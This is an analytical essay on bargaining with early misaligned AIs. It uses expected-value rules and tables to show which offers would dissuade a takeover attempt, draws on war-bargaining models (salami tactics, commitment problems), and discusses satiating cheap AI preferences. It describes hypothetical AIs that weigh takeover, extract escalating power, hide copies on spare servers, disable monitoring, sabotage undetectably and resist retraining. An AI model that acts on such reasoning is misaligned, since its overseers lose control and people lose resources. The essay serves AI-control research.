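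An AI that wants power for itself has even less to hope for from a successor. If two AIs each want servers for themselves, their shared desire makes them rivals, so Redwood Research thinks that self-regarding preferences basically rule out the first route. Hardening could therefore make an early AI more willing to deal with people, because a later AI's victory would bring it nothing. An AI that wanted AIs as a group to be in charge would have less reason to deal with people, since almost any successor's takeover would give it what it wanted.

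### A rule for accepting an offer

Suppose an AI must choose between attempting a takeover and accepting an offer. It values total control at 1, and it values both getting caught and cooperating but not receiving what it was offered at 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The offer, x, has a value to the AI of u(x), somewhere between 0 and 1. If the AI thinks there is a probability c that people will pay, accepting has an expected value of c × u(x). The AI therefore accepts if

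c × u(x) ≥ p

Suppose p is 0.01, the upper limit for an early AI, and c is 0.5. The offer then has to be worth at least 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, or a fiftieth of what total control is worth to the AI. An AI that trusted the promise completely would accept half as much. If it thought the promise had only a 1 per cent chance of being kept, the offer would have to be worth as much as total control.

The table applies this rule to five AIs that want power for its own sake. In the table, s is the AI's share of everything there is to own or control.

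| What the AI wants | Value of the offer to the AI | Smallest offer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, with every unit worth the same | s | 2% of everything |
| Resources, with steeply diminishing returns | s^0.1 | About 10⁻¹⁷ of everything |
| The largest possible lead over people | The gap between the shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 2% of everything, if the total is fixed |
| A majority share | 1 above half, otherwise 0 | No minority share, but a promised 2% chance of control |
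| Independence | 0 if people can take the grant back | No revocable grant of any size |

The numbers are invented, and real desires would be messier. But all of these AIs want power as an end, and the smallest offer each would accept ranges from almost nothing to more than people could give. A terminal desire for power therefore doesn't by itself mean that no offer could satisfy an AI. How much people would have to offer depends on how the value the AI places on power rises with the amount, and people still have to be able to accept giving that much.

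An AI that wants power only as a means won't necessarily accept a small offer either. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, and the number it could make was proportional to its resources, it would also refuse any offer below 2 per cent.

### From a cent to a majority

For the AI with diminishing returns, the smallest acceptable share solves s^0.1 = 0.02. Raising both sides to the tenth power gives s = 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. If everything were worth $1,000 trillion, that share would be worth about one cent.

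Redwood Research gives several reasons why an AI might not care much about having everything. It might want some easily achieved form of well-being for itself, or care about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. It might want paperclips without valuing a million of them a million times as much as one. Redwood Research thinks such diminishing returns would help but aren't necessary. It argues that even an early AI whose desire grows in proportion to what it gets might be worth paying, because its prospects are so poor and its help against later AIs could be so valuable.

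If total resources are fixed, an AI that wants a lead over people would accept the same offers as one with a linear desire for resources, because every server it gains is one that people lose. If the AI's share is s, people have 1 − s, and its lead is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. This lead ranges from −1, when people have everything, to 1, when the AI does. Adding 1 and halving the result gives s, so the two desires produce the same choices.

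Different offers would satisfy the two desires when cooperation increases the total. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and the AI's cooperation would raise this to 200, whether or not people gave it anything in return. An AI that simply wants resources, and would have accepted 2 per cent of the 100, would accept 1 per cent of the 200, because both are 2 units.

For the AI that wants a lead, much of what would make a deal attractive to people counts as a loss, because any growth that goes to them puts it further behind. If it attempts a takeover, it has a 1 per cent chance of being 100 units ahead and a 99 per cent chance of being 100 behind, for an average of 98 behind. If it cooperates and people don't give it the share they promised, it ends up 200 behind. For cooperation to match the takeover's average, people would have to promise it 51 per cent of the larger total.

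The AI that wants a majority refuses 49 per cent even if it trusts the promise completely. Redwood Research discusses such indivisible demands using James Fearon's work on why wars happen, and gives the status of Jerusalem as a historical example. Two sides that can't divide something can still hold a lottery for it. Both should prefer a lottery that matches their odds of winning a fight to the fight itself, because fighting harms both sides. If the AI in the example thinks a promise has a 50 per cent chance of being kept, a promised 2 per cent chance of control is worth 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to it, as much as an attempted takeover.

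Like Fearon, Redwood Research thinks truly indivisible demands are rare. When they do occur, the lottery may be hard to arrange, because the AI would have to believe that people would hand over the world if they lost the draw. If it thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of that, it would want a 20 per cent chance of winning. Even if its chance of winning were only 2 per cent, people who meant to keep their promise would accept twice the risk of losing control that the AI poses without a deal. The lottery would make sense for them only if the AI's help reduced the danger from later AIs by more than that.

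### When nobody may take it back

A larger offer doesn't help with the AI that wants independence. If people can revoke a grant, the grant is worth 0 to this AI, and c × 0 never reaches 0.01. They would have to offer it something different, such as servers people couldn't access.

A desire for independence would be much easier to satisfy if the AI didn't mind that people *could* interfere, as long as they didn't. In the last section's example, there was a 2 per cent chance each month that the company would take back the agent's servers, so the agent had about a 30 per cent chance of still having them after five years. If an AI therefore valued the grant at 0.3, accepting would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, far more than the 0.01 it could expect from a takeover. It would refuse only if it cared solely about keeping the servers for more than about 16 years, when the chance of still having them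 would be below 2 per cent.

Developers would need to know whether an AI wanted people not to interfere with it or wanted them to be unable to interfere. They might satisfy the first, milder desire with a reliable promise, and improve the offer by showing the AI a record of kept promises. To satisfy the second, they would have to give up the ability to correct a mistake, and an AI that people can't stop may have less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

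### What happens as takeover gets easier

The acceptance rule gives quite different results for AIs with better chances of taking over. In this table, c is still 0.5:

| Chance of takeover | Linear desire, or a lead over a fixed total | Diminishing returns, s^0.1 | Majority share, offered as a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 10⁻¹⁷ | 2% chance of control |
| 10% | 20% | About one ten-millionth | 20% chance of control |
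| 40% | 80% | About 11% | 80% chance of control |
| 60% | No offer works | No offer works | No offer works |

The AI that wants strict independence refuses a revocable grant in every row. In the last row, the others refuse too, because an attempted takeover is worth 0.6, while even a promise of everything is worth only 0.5 to an AI that sees a 50% chance of it being kept. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AIs to prefer safe gains to gambles, reaches the same general conclusion that a deal is possible only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

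The AI with diminishing returns would settle for a tiny share if it had a 1 per cent chance of taking over, but it would want about a ninth of everything if that chance were 40 per cent. With other forms of diminishing returns, a small offer is enough even when the chance is high. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and e is about 2.718. In its main example, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay, and about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. At the same odds, the AI whose desire follows s^0.1 would demand 82 per cent of everything.

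The difference is how much the AI can still gain from total control after it has been given something. Under the function in *Risk-Averse AIs*, $394 is worth 0.98, so the rest of the universe adds only 0.02. Under s^0.1, half of everything is worth about 0.93 and the other half adds 0.07, enough to make a gamble tempting when the odds are good. Redwood Research suggests people might be able to make deals with AIs that have diminishing returns even once those AIs have a substantial chance of taking over. That holds if the value of power levels off early, but not for every desire with diminishing returns.

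Large offers are also harder to believe, so c may fall as x rises. In Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. He supposes that they have a 50 per cent chance of following through, and that the AI halves the offer's value again because it can't fully trust its evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of all future resources to an AI with a linear desire, which is enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. Finnveden hesitates to give up so much for that.

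Deals could also be useful for only a short time. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that if AI improves very quickly, a company might go almost directly from having an AI it can control without paying to having one it can't afford to pay. On the numbers above, a company would have to offer an AI with a linear desire ten times as much if the AI's chance of takeover rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

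### Whether people could accept the price

Giving 2 per cent of everything to an AI with only a 1 per cent chance of taking over could be worthwhile if the deal also reduces the risk from later AIs. Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance of losing control to a later AI, and an early AI's confession would reduce this to 20 per cent. Without the deal, people would keep 70 per cent of the future on average. With it, they would keep 98 per cent in the 80 per cent of cases where they stay in control, or about 78 per cent on average. People would come out ahead if the deal reduced the later risk by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

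The gain is a loss for the later AIs, so it depends on the early AI not siding with them. Finnveden notes that if all AIs acted as one group, all people acted as another, and both valued resources linearly, neither group could gain without the other losing as much. An AI that wants resources for itself has no such loyalty to other AIs, which is another reason people might be able to buy its help.

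Redwood Research guesses that most of the things AIs might plausibly value will be unrelated to human values instead of directly opposed to them. The main obstacle to satisfying an AI would then usually be cost. This seems reasonable for an AI that wants paperclips or servers, since people can build more of both. It is less convincing for an AI that wants dominance, because it wants people to have less than it does, and that conflicts with what they want however rich everybody becomes. A desire for independence needn't conflict with anything people value for its own sake, but it does conflict with their means of keeping AIs safe.

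Redwood Research's guess applies fairly well if hardening mostly produces a desire for resources, as seems likely for agents that do office work, but it would apply poorly if training on contests produced a desire for rank.

Some AIs might want both harmless and abhorrent things. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that people could reasonably refuse to trade with such an AI unless it could commit to using its influence only for the harmless ones. A deal with an early AI gives it influence that later AIs would otherwise have, so people should also consider whether its values are worse than those they expect later AIs to have. The author suspects that early AIs' values may be more like human ones, but expects both sides to be very unsure what the AIs would value after reflection.

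People also have to be able to deliver what they promise. According to the same taxonomy, nobody alive can commit the resources of the far future, and a small research group can't offer what only an AI's developer controls. A company could promise modest sums, or agree not to run copies of the AI on certain tasks, but it couldn't credibly promise 2 per cent of everything. For an AI with a linear desire, the difficulty may therefore be finding anybody able to make the offer, even when the offer would be worth making.

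Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, adds that other AIs may compete for the same AI's help by offering it a share of what they would gain from a takeover, so humans might have to offer more. He is most optimistic about offers that appeal to the parts of an AI's motivation that concern the short term or that a small amount of resources would satisfy. Other AIs would find it hard to outbid humans for the help of an AI like the one in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe.

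### When silence is worth something

The rule assumes that an AI without a deal either takes over or gets nothing. But an AI that is easy to satisfy might expect to get something without a deal or a takeover. Finnveden considers AIs that want no more than a millionth of the universe's resources. If such an AI helped people prevent a takeover, he thinks at least one person in a thousand would probably want to give it a thousandth of what they had in return, even without having promised anything, and that would be enough to satisfy it.

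Finnveden guesses that if an AI is easy to satisfy, a strong promise might raise its chance of payment by about 10 percentage points. An offer might therefore make the least difference to the AIs that are easiest to satisfy, because they already have good reason to cooperate. He sees more room for influence where an AI wants something that only its developer can provide, such as control over all future copies of itself. The developer couldn't provide that if it had released the AI's weights widely.

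Other AIs may have something to lose by coming forward. Redwood Research points out that people could learn about an AI's goals from a negotiation, while the AI would by default forget the negotiation. People could then use what they had learned to retrain it. This risk matters especially to an AI that wants freedom from interference. If it values its present, limited freedom at 0.05 and expects to keep it by staying silent, an offer has to be worth 0.05 after the discount for doubt, five times as much as in the original example. A promise not to retrain an AI because of what it reveals might persuade it more than a larger payment would.

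### Learning the shape of a desire

How much we would have to offer an agent in a deal depends on how much it would value a million more servers, and we can't infer that from the rent it will pay for its spare ones.

Small gambles can be equally misleading. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so its desire for money looks almost linear. Yet in the paper's main example, where a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and a promised payment has a 51 per cent chance of being made, about $3.94 million would be enough to make this AI cooperate. An AI whose desire really was linear would demand 98 per cent of everything it could gain from a successful takeover. A test with prizes of a few thousand dollars would hardly distinguish the two AIs.

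Developers might instead try to shape the desire. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts, partly because of Turner's argument, that training will probably reinforce acquiring resources and that a drive to acquire them may be hard to prevent. It proposes making the AI value extra resources less the more it already has. In one method, the developer repeatedly offers the AI real choices, such as between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10, rewards cautious choices, and lets the AI spend its winnings. In early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

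Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so the most important case will remain untested. The method also targets resources. An AI that wanted to outrank people might learn to take the $4 every time and still want a majority of everything, because choices between small sums of money don't let it act on its desire for rank. To cover dominance, developers would presumably have to include choices about what others receive, like those in the experiments on people.

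So far, money hasn't been an especially effective offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it raise its objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Since the money went to causes, the experiment didn't test whether the model wanted resources for itself.

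Carlsmith suggests that developers who don't know what an AI wants could offer it something useful for many purposes, such as limited control over a secure group of computers, and watch what it does. An AI that wanted computing capacity as a means would start using it for something. If the AI kept the capacity without using it and asked for more, developers would have some evidence that it wanted capacity for its own sake, and could start to find out how much would satisfy it.

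## When the payment is itself power

Carlsmith suggested finding out what an AI wants by giving it limited control over a secure group of computers. If it wants power, the test already gives it a little, and a full deal would give it more. Most payments, such as a donation to an animal shelter, don't help an AI escape or make it more dangerous in other ways. Servers, money and permissions might, so each payment of this kind can put the AI in a position to ask for more.

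### A price that can keep rising

The last section treated an AI's chance of taking over as fixed. Suppose instead that the chance grows with what people pay. The AI values every unit of resources equally and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will honour any arrangement, including one that lets it keep what it already has. By the acceptance rule, it demands a share s of everything equal to twice its chance of takeover, p. That chance starts at 1 per cent and rises with the share the AI holds:

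p = 0.01 + ks

The number k measures leverage, meaning how much a share of resources adds to the AI's chance of taking over.

| Round | Demand if k = 0.25 | Demand if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 6% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 3.75% | 30% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 62% |
| 6 | 3.9% | More than everything |

Each new demand equals 0.02 plus 2k times the last one, so the demands settle only if k is below 0.5. With k at 0.25, they settle at 4 per cent. The AI's chance of takeover is then 2 per cent, and it has no reason to ask for more. With k at 0.5, the demand rises by two percentage points every round, and with k at 1 it also never settles.

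More trust would raise that threshold. If the AI thinks people will keep their word with probability c, its demands level off whenever k is below c. With k at 0.5 and c at 0.8, they level off at about 3.3 per cent. A record of kept promises can therefore end the escalation as well as reduce the AI's first demand.

If an AI's demands for power will eventually level off, people can work out how much power it would end up with and decide whether they can accept that before they give it any. Otherwise, meeting the first demand only gains them time.

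### Salami tactics

The people in this example keep paying without looking ahead. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studies what happens when both sides do look ahead. In his model, one state repeatedly proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round.

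Fearon proves that a threatened state will give up territory a thin slice at a time rather than fight at once, even though each concession strengthens its rival. Strategists call this "salami tactics". The result holds if the territory is finely divisible, neither state likes risk, and a small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Suppose war would cost the threatened state the value of controlling the whole territory for one round, and each state values the next round at 90 per cent of the present one. If territory had no effect on strength, the threatened state would give up a tenth of the territory, once. Because territory does affect strength, looking ahead leads the state to give up only a hundredth at a time, but it does so every round. If it starts with half the territory, it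 has nothing left after 50 rounds.

The outcome depends on how much extra territory adds to a state's chance of winning. If it adds little, the concessions lead to a stable division. If it adds a lot, the state that starts ahead gradually eliminates the other, or nearly does.

That last result calls for caution about the AI example, because people start far ahead of an early AI. The AI gains ground in the example only because, when k is 1, its chance of takeover is always higher than its share, even when it holds nothing. That might be true of an AI that already writes a company's code and guards its computers, but it is less plausible for one that people can easily switch off.

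### A sudden jump in strength

Fearon's peaceful result can fail when a small concession gives one side a large advantage, as when a state gains the far bank of a river. An AI might gain such an advantage from a single copy of itself on servers that nobody else controls. The company could stop the AI before making that concession, but perhaps not afterwards.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars, whether they come from a concession or another cause, such as economic growth. To avoid war, the side that is about to become stronger would have to promise its rival a generous share later, but once stronger, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

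Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of winning a conflict with an AI now, and a conflict would permanently destroy a fifth of everything the two sides could share. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the total to people. If the AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 50 per cent, people can wait, concede 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent and keep 60. If it is about to rise to 70 per cent, they would have to concede 56 per cent and keep only 44, so they would do better to fight now. If both sides are patient, people do better to fight now when the AI's chance is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that a conflict destroys, which is 25 percentage points in this example.

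In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can lead to war between sufficiently patient states. Powell shows that this result depends on assuming that war causes a single loss, which matters little to patient states. If war does lasting damage, only a fairly large jump will cause one. People could therefore risk payments that slightly strengthen an AI, but they should be much more careful about any payment that removes their ability to stop it.

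An early AI faces the opposite shift in power. Newer models will soon replace it, so it may never be in a stronger position than it is now, and people will find it easier to break their promises to it later. By Powell's reasoning, this gives the AI some reason to act while it can, although even a doubtful deal is better than a 1 per cent chance of success.

### Paying without adding leverage

Three obvious ways to pay an AI without making it more dangerous are to delay the payment, limit how the AI can use it, or pay in something that gives no leverage. Redwood Research's proposal already includes delay, since the foundation would hold most of the money in trust. In the example, k would be zero until the foundation paid out, so the AI's demand would stay at 2 per cent.

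An impatient AI would demand much more. If it valued each year 10 per cent less than the one before, a payment in 20 years would be worth about 12 per cent of an immediate one, and its demand would rise from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent. Redwood Research accepts that delaying payment won't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that even AIs that care about the distant future might want influence immediately, because many people who care about it do.

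*Limits on use* would let an AI have servers now but keep it from using them to attack anyone, perhaps by cutting them off from every network. This reduces k, but it may also make the servers less valuable to the AI. If the limits cut k from 1 to 0.25 but halved the servers' value, the AI would demand four times its chance of takeover instead of twice. Its demands would then rise from 4 to 8 to 12 per cent, and would still never settle. For the demands to settle, the limits would have to reduce k by more or the servers' value by less.

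An AI that wants something besides power can be paid in goods that give it no leverage, such as high scores, praise or donations to charity. An AI that wanted real power would refuse a simulated empire, but one that wanted only the experience of ruling might accept it, much as one kind of miser might accept a drug that made him feel rich.

| What the AI wants | Payment held in trust | Servers with limits on use | Goods without leverage |
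|---|---|---|---|
| Resources eventually | Satisfies it | Satisfies it if owning them is enough | Doesn't |
| Resources now | Doesn't | Satisfies it if owning them is enough | Doesn't |
| Freedom from interference | Doesn't, because trustees decide | Doesn't, because somebody enforces the limits | Doesn't |
| Command over others | Only if the trustees later allow it | Perhaps, if it can direct other AIs | Only if a simulation is enough |
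| Rank above people | Only if people later accept a lower rank | Doesn't, because people still have more | Only if a title or a score is enough |

A desire for freedom from interference fares worst, because each safeguard leaves somebody able to interfere.

The safeguards also make a payment harder for an AI to trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that an AI has no legal right to own property and might expect people to take back whatever they gave it. The essay therefore favours quick payments that the AI can verify and nobody can reverse. But it warns that payments the AI can spend freely and use to gain lasting influence are the most likely to help it take over. An irreversible donation to an animal shelter is both easy to trust and safe, but when an AI wants power itself, the features that make a payment easy to trust can also make it dangerous.

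### Satisfying the cheap desires

Developers could try to satisfy an AI's other unintended desires instead of negotiating over power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes satiation, which means giving AIs nearly everything they want that takes little to grant, as long as they aren't caught undermining their developers' control. It compares such desires to hunger, which a good person can feel but which can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no other way to eat.

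The main candidate is a desire for high scores. Developers could give an AI's work the top score, and even compute the resulting training update, without using the updated model. The AI would get what it wanted and have less reason to cheat on work that people can't easily check, such as safety research.

The developer finds the right payment by offering the AI two options for an ordinary task. One is a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The other is a 99 per cent chance of the thing the AI wants most among those the developer can easily provide, and otherwise a neutral outcome such as an average score. The developer adjusts the guaranteed payment until the AI finds the two options about equally good, and repeats this for other kinds of task. From then on, the AI receives that payment whenever it appears to cooperate.

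An AI whose desires are all easy to satisfy should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is more than 0.99 times the chance that developers will keep paying it. Even if it put the chance of continued payment at only 50 per cent, it would need a more than 49.5 per cent chance of success. Redwood Research doesn't expect this to restrain a vastly superhuman AI that isn't mostly aligned.

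A small trial shows how hard it may be to learn what an AI wants. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a draft of the proposal and offered a choice of this kind. It denied having such preferences in both attempts, but in one it still picked a $50 donation to charity. The model may have been right about itself, or it may have denied the preferences to avoid looking bad.

### When a cheap request isn't cheap

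Redwood Research lists four kinds of preference that are hard to satisfy:

- wanting to do direct harm, such as disabling monitoring or hiding errors
- wanting influence over the model that the company actually uses, especially for its most important work
- wanting things that others could grant or withhold far away or in the future, where developers have little control
- wanting cheap goods because they lead to long-term power

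The last kind is the hardest to recognise. A high score is easy to give, but an AI might want one to help preserve its goals in later models. Likewise, one agent might ask for two spare servers because it likes having a reserve, and another because it plans to hide a copy of itself on them. The requests look the same, but two servers would satisfy only the first agent.

In this respect, an AI that wants a little power for its own sake may be easier to satisfy than one that wants power as a means to something ambitious. The AI in Turner's weak case, which buys slightly more compute than it needs, looks like a good candidate for satiation, but the one in his strong case, which secretly copies itself to other machines, doesn't.

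Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied desires could also make it more dangerous. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose unintended motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the ambitious ones have little competition and can determine most of its decisions. The proposal compares this to feeding people who oppose a government, which can leave them with more time and energy to organise a rebellion.

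The AI would still have something to lose. Suppose the easily provided rewards are worth 0.9 to it and achieving its ambition is worth 0.1. Suppose also that sabotage would certainly achieve the ambition if undetected, but that the AI would lose everything if caught. Sabotage would then be worth the risk only if the chance of escaping detection was above 90 per cent. Satiation would therefore deter crude sabotage but might encourage the kind that people can hardly ever detect. Before relying on satiation, developers would need good evidence that an AI had almost no ambitious motives, which is harder to get than evidence that it likes high scores.

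### Whether paying power would feed the desire

If rewards can turn a means into an end, paying an AI in power during training might strengthen the desire for power that the payment was meant to satisfy. No experiment in this literature tests that directly. Redwood Research comes closest to discussing it in its worry about "hedonic adaptation", where training a satiated AI further to make it work hard means that cheap payments no longer satisfy it or that it cares less about losing them.

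The earlier eight-attempt calculation suggests that the effect would depend on how the AI got the power. Training strengthened the tendency to rent spare servers because attempts with spares succeeded more often. If every attempt came with the same servers, they wouldn't explain why some attempts did better than others, so there would be no particular reason for training to strengthen a tendency to acquire them. But if the AI got extra servers only when it bargained for them, and they helped it succeed, training would reinforce the bargaining.

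Developers could avoid much of this risk by paying only after training, when the model's weights no longer change. They would still have to prevent records of those payments from shaping later models. Redwood Research expects that models trained on news of such deals might ask for one, even if they had nothing to offer. Models trained on accounts of AIs gaining servers by making demands might learn to make demands too.

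### Would the AI keep its side?

So far, the doubts have mostly been about whether people would pay the AI. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people shouldn't let an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a promised share of the universe, because the AI wouldn't keep its promise.

One reason it gives is that AIs are unlikely to have anything like human honour. People benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, and evolution could more easily give them a dislike of cheating than an ability to work out when cheating would benefit them. According to the companion, training probably wouldn't give AIs the same dislike. Even human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as it did when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans.

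A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, since nobody could punish it. A binding commitment would solve this, but only if people could recognise one. The companion compares them to used-car buyers. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000, a broken one is worth nothing, and every seller asks $8,000. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart should buy only if at least 80 per cent of them work, so dishonest sellers can ruin the market for honest ones.

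Agents that can read each other's minds could avoid this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is different. But people can't read an AI well enough to prove what it will do once it is far more intelligent.

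*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep their deals, but denies that a weak AI's promise would bind the stronger AI it grew into, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

This is a strong argument against giving an AI control now in return for kindness later. It is much weaker against asking an early AI to reveal a security hole, because people can check the hole before they give the AI anything in return. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* presents trades for evidence of misalignment that people can verify immediately as the most promising. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to check. Redwood Research hopes that an AI would keep such a promise because it would own a stake in a future that people control. But if that stake consists of power the AI can already use, it may also make a takeover more likely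 to succeed.

### When taking less pays more

An AI that broke its promises might still gain by leaving people something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers a superintelligence that wants resources and cares nothing for human welfare. If people can credibly punish theft, it trades with them. If they can't punish it but can flee to a rival AI, it takes less so that they stay. If they can't flee either, a patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.

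Suppose the AI could take 100 units from people this year and 10 in every later year, or tax them 40 units every year. If it values each year at δ times the one before, it prefers to tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the 100 units it could steal at first, s is the 10 it could take each year afterwards, and T is the tax of 40. This gives 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes people if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance if they threatened to produce no more than they needed to survive.

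The argument depends on people continuing to produce something the AI can't get with fewer resources another way. If the AI could take everything and use the land and energy to run machines that yielded 50 units a year, it would get more every year by stealing than by taxing people 40 units, however patient it was. Thompson replies that a superintelligence may have better uses for its own capacity than work people can do. This reply holds only while the resources that keep people alive produce more for the AI than they would in any other use.

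People could also survive on these terms without being free. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which the AI would keep people healthy enough to work. An AI that wanted command over people would have a further reason to keep them alive, since it would need people to command, but they would have little say in how it treated them.

The two arguments concern AIs that people can no longer control. In Redwood Research's deals, the AI helps before it receives most of its payment, so people don't have to rely much on its promises. If they instead paid it early in power, such as servers that nobody could take back, they would have to trust it for everything they still hoped to get from the deal.
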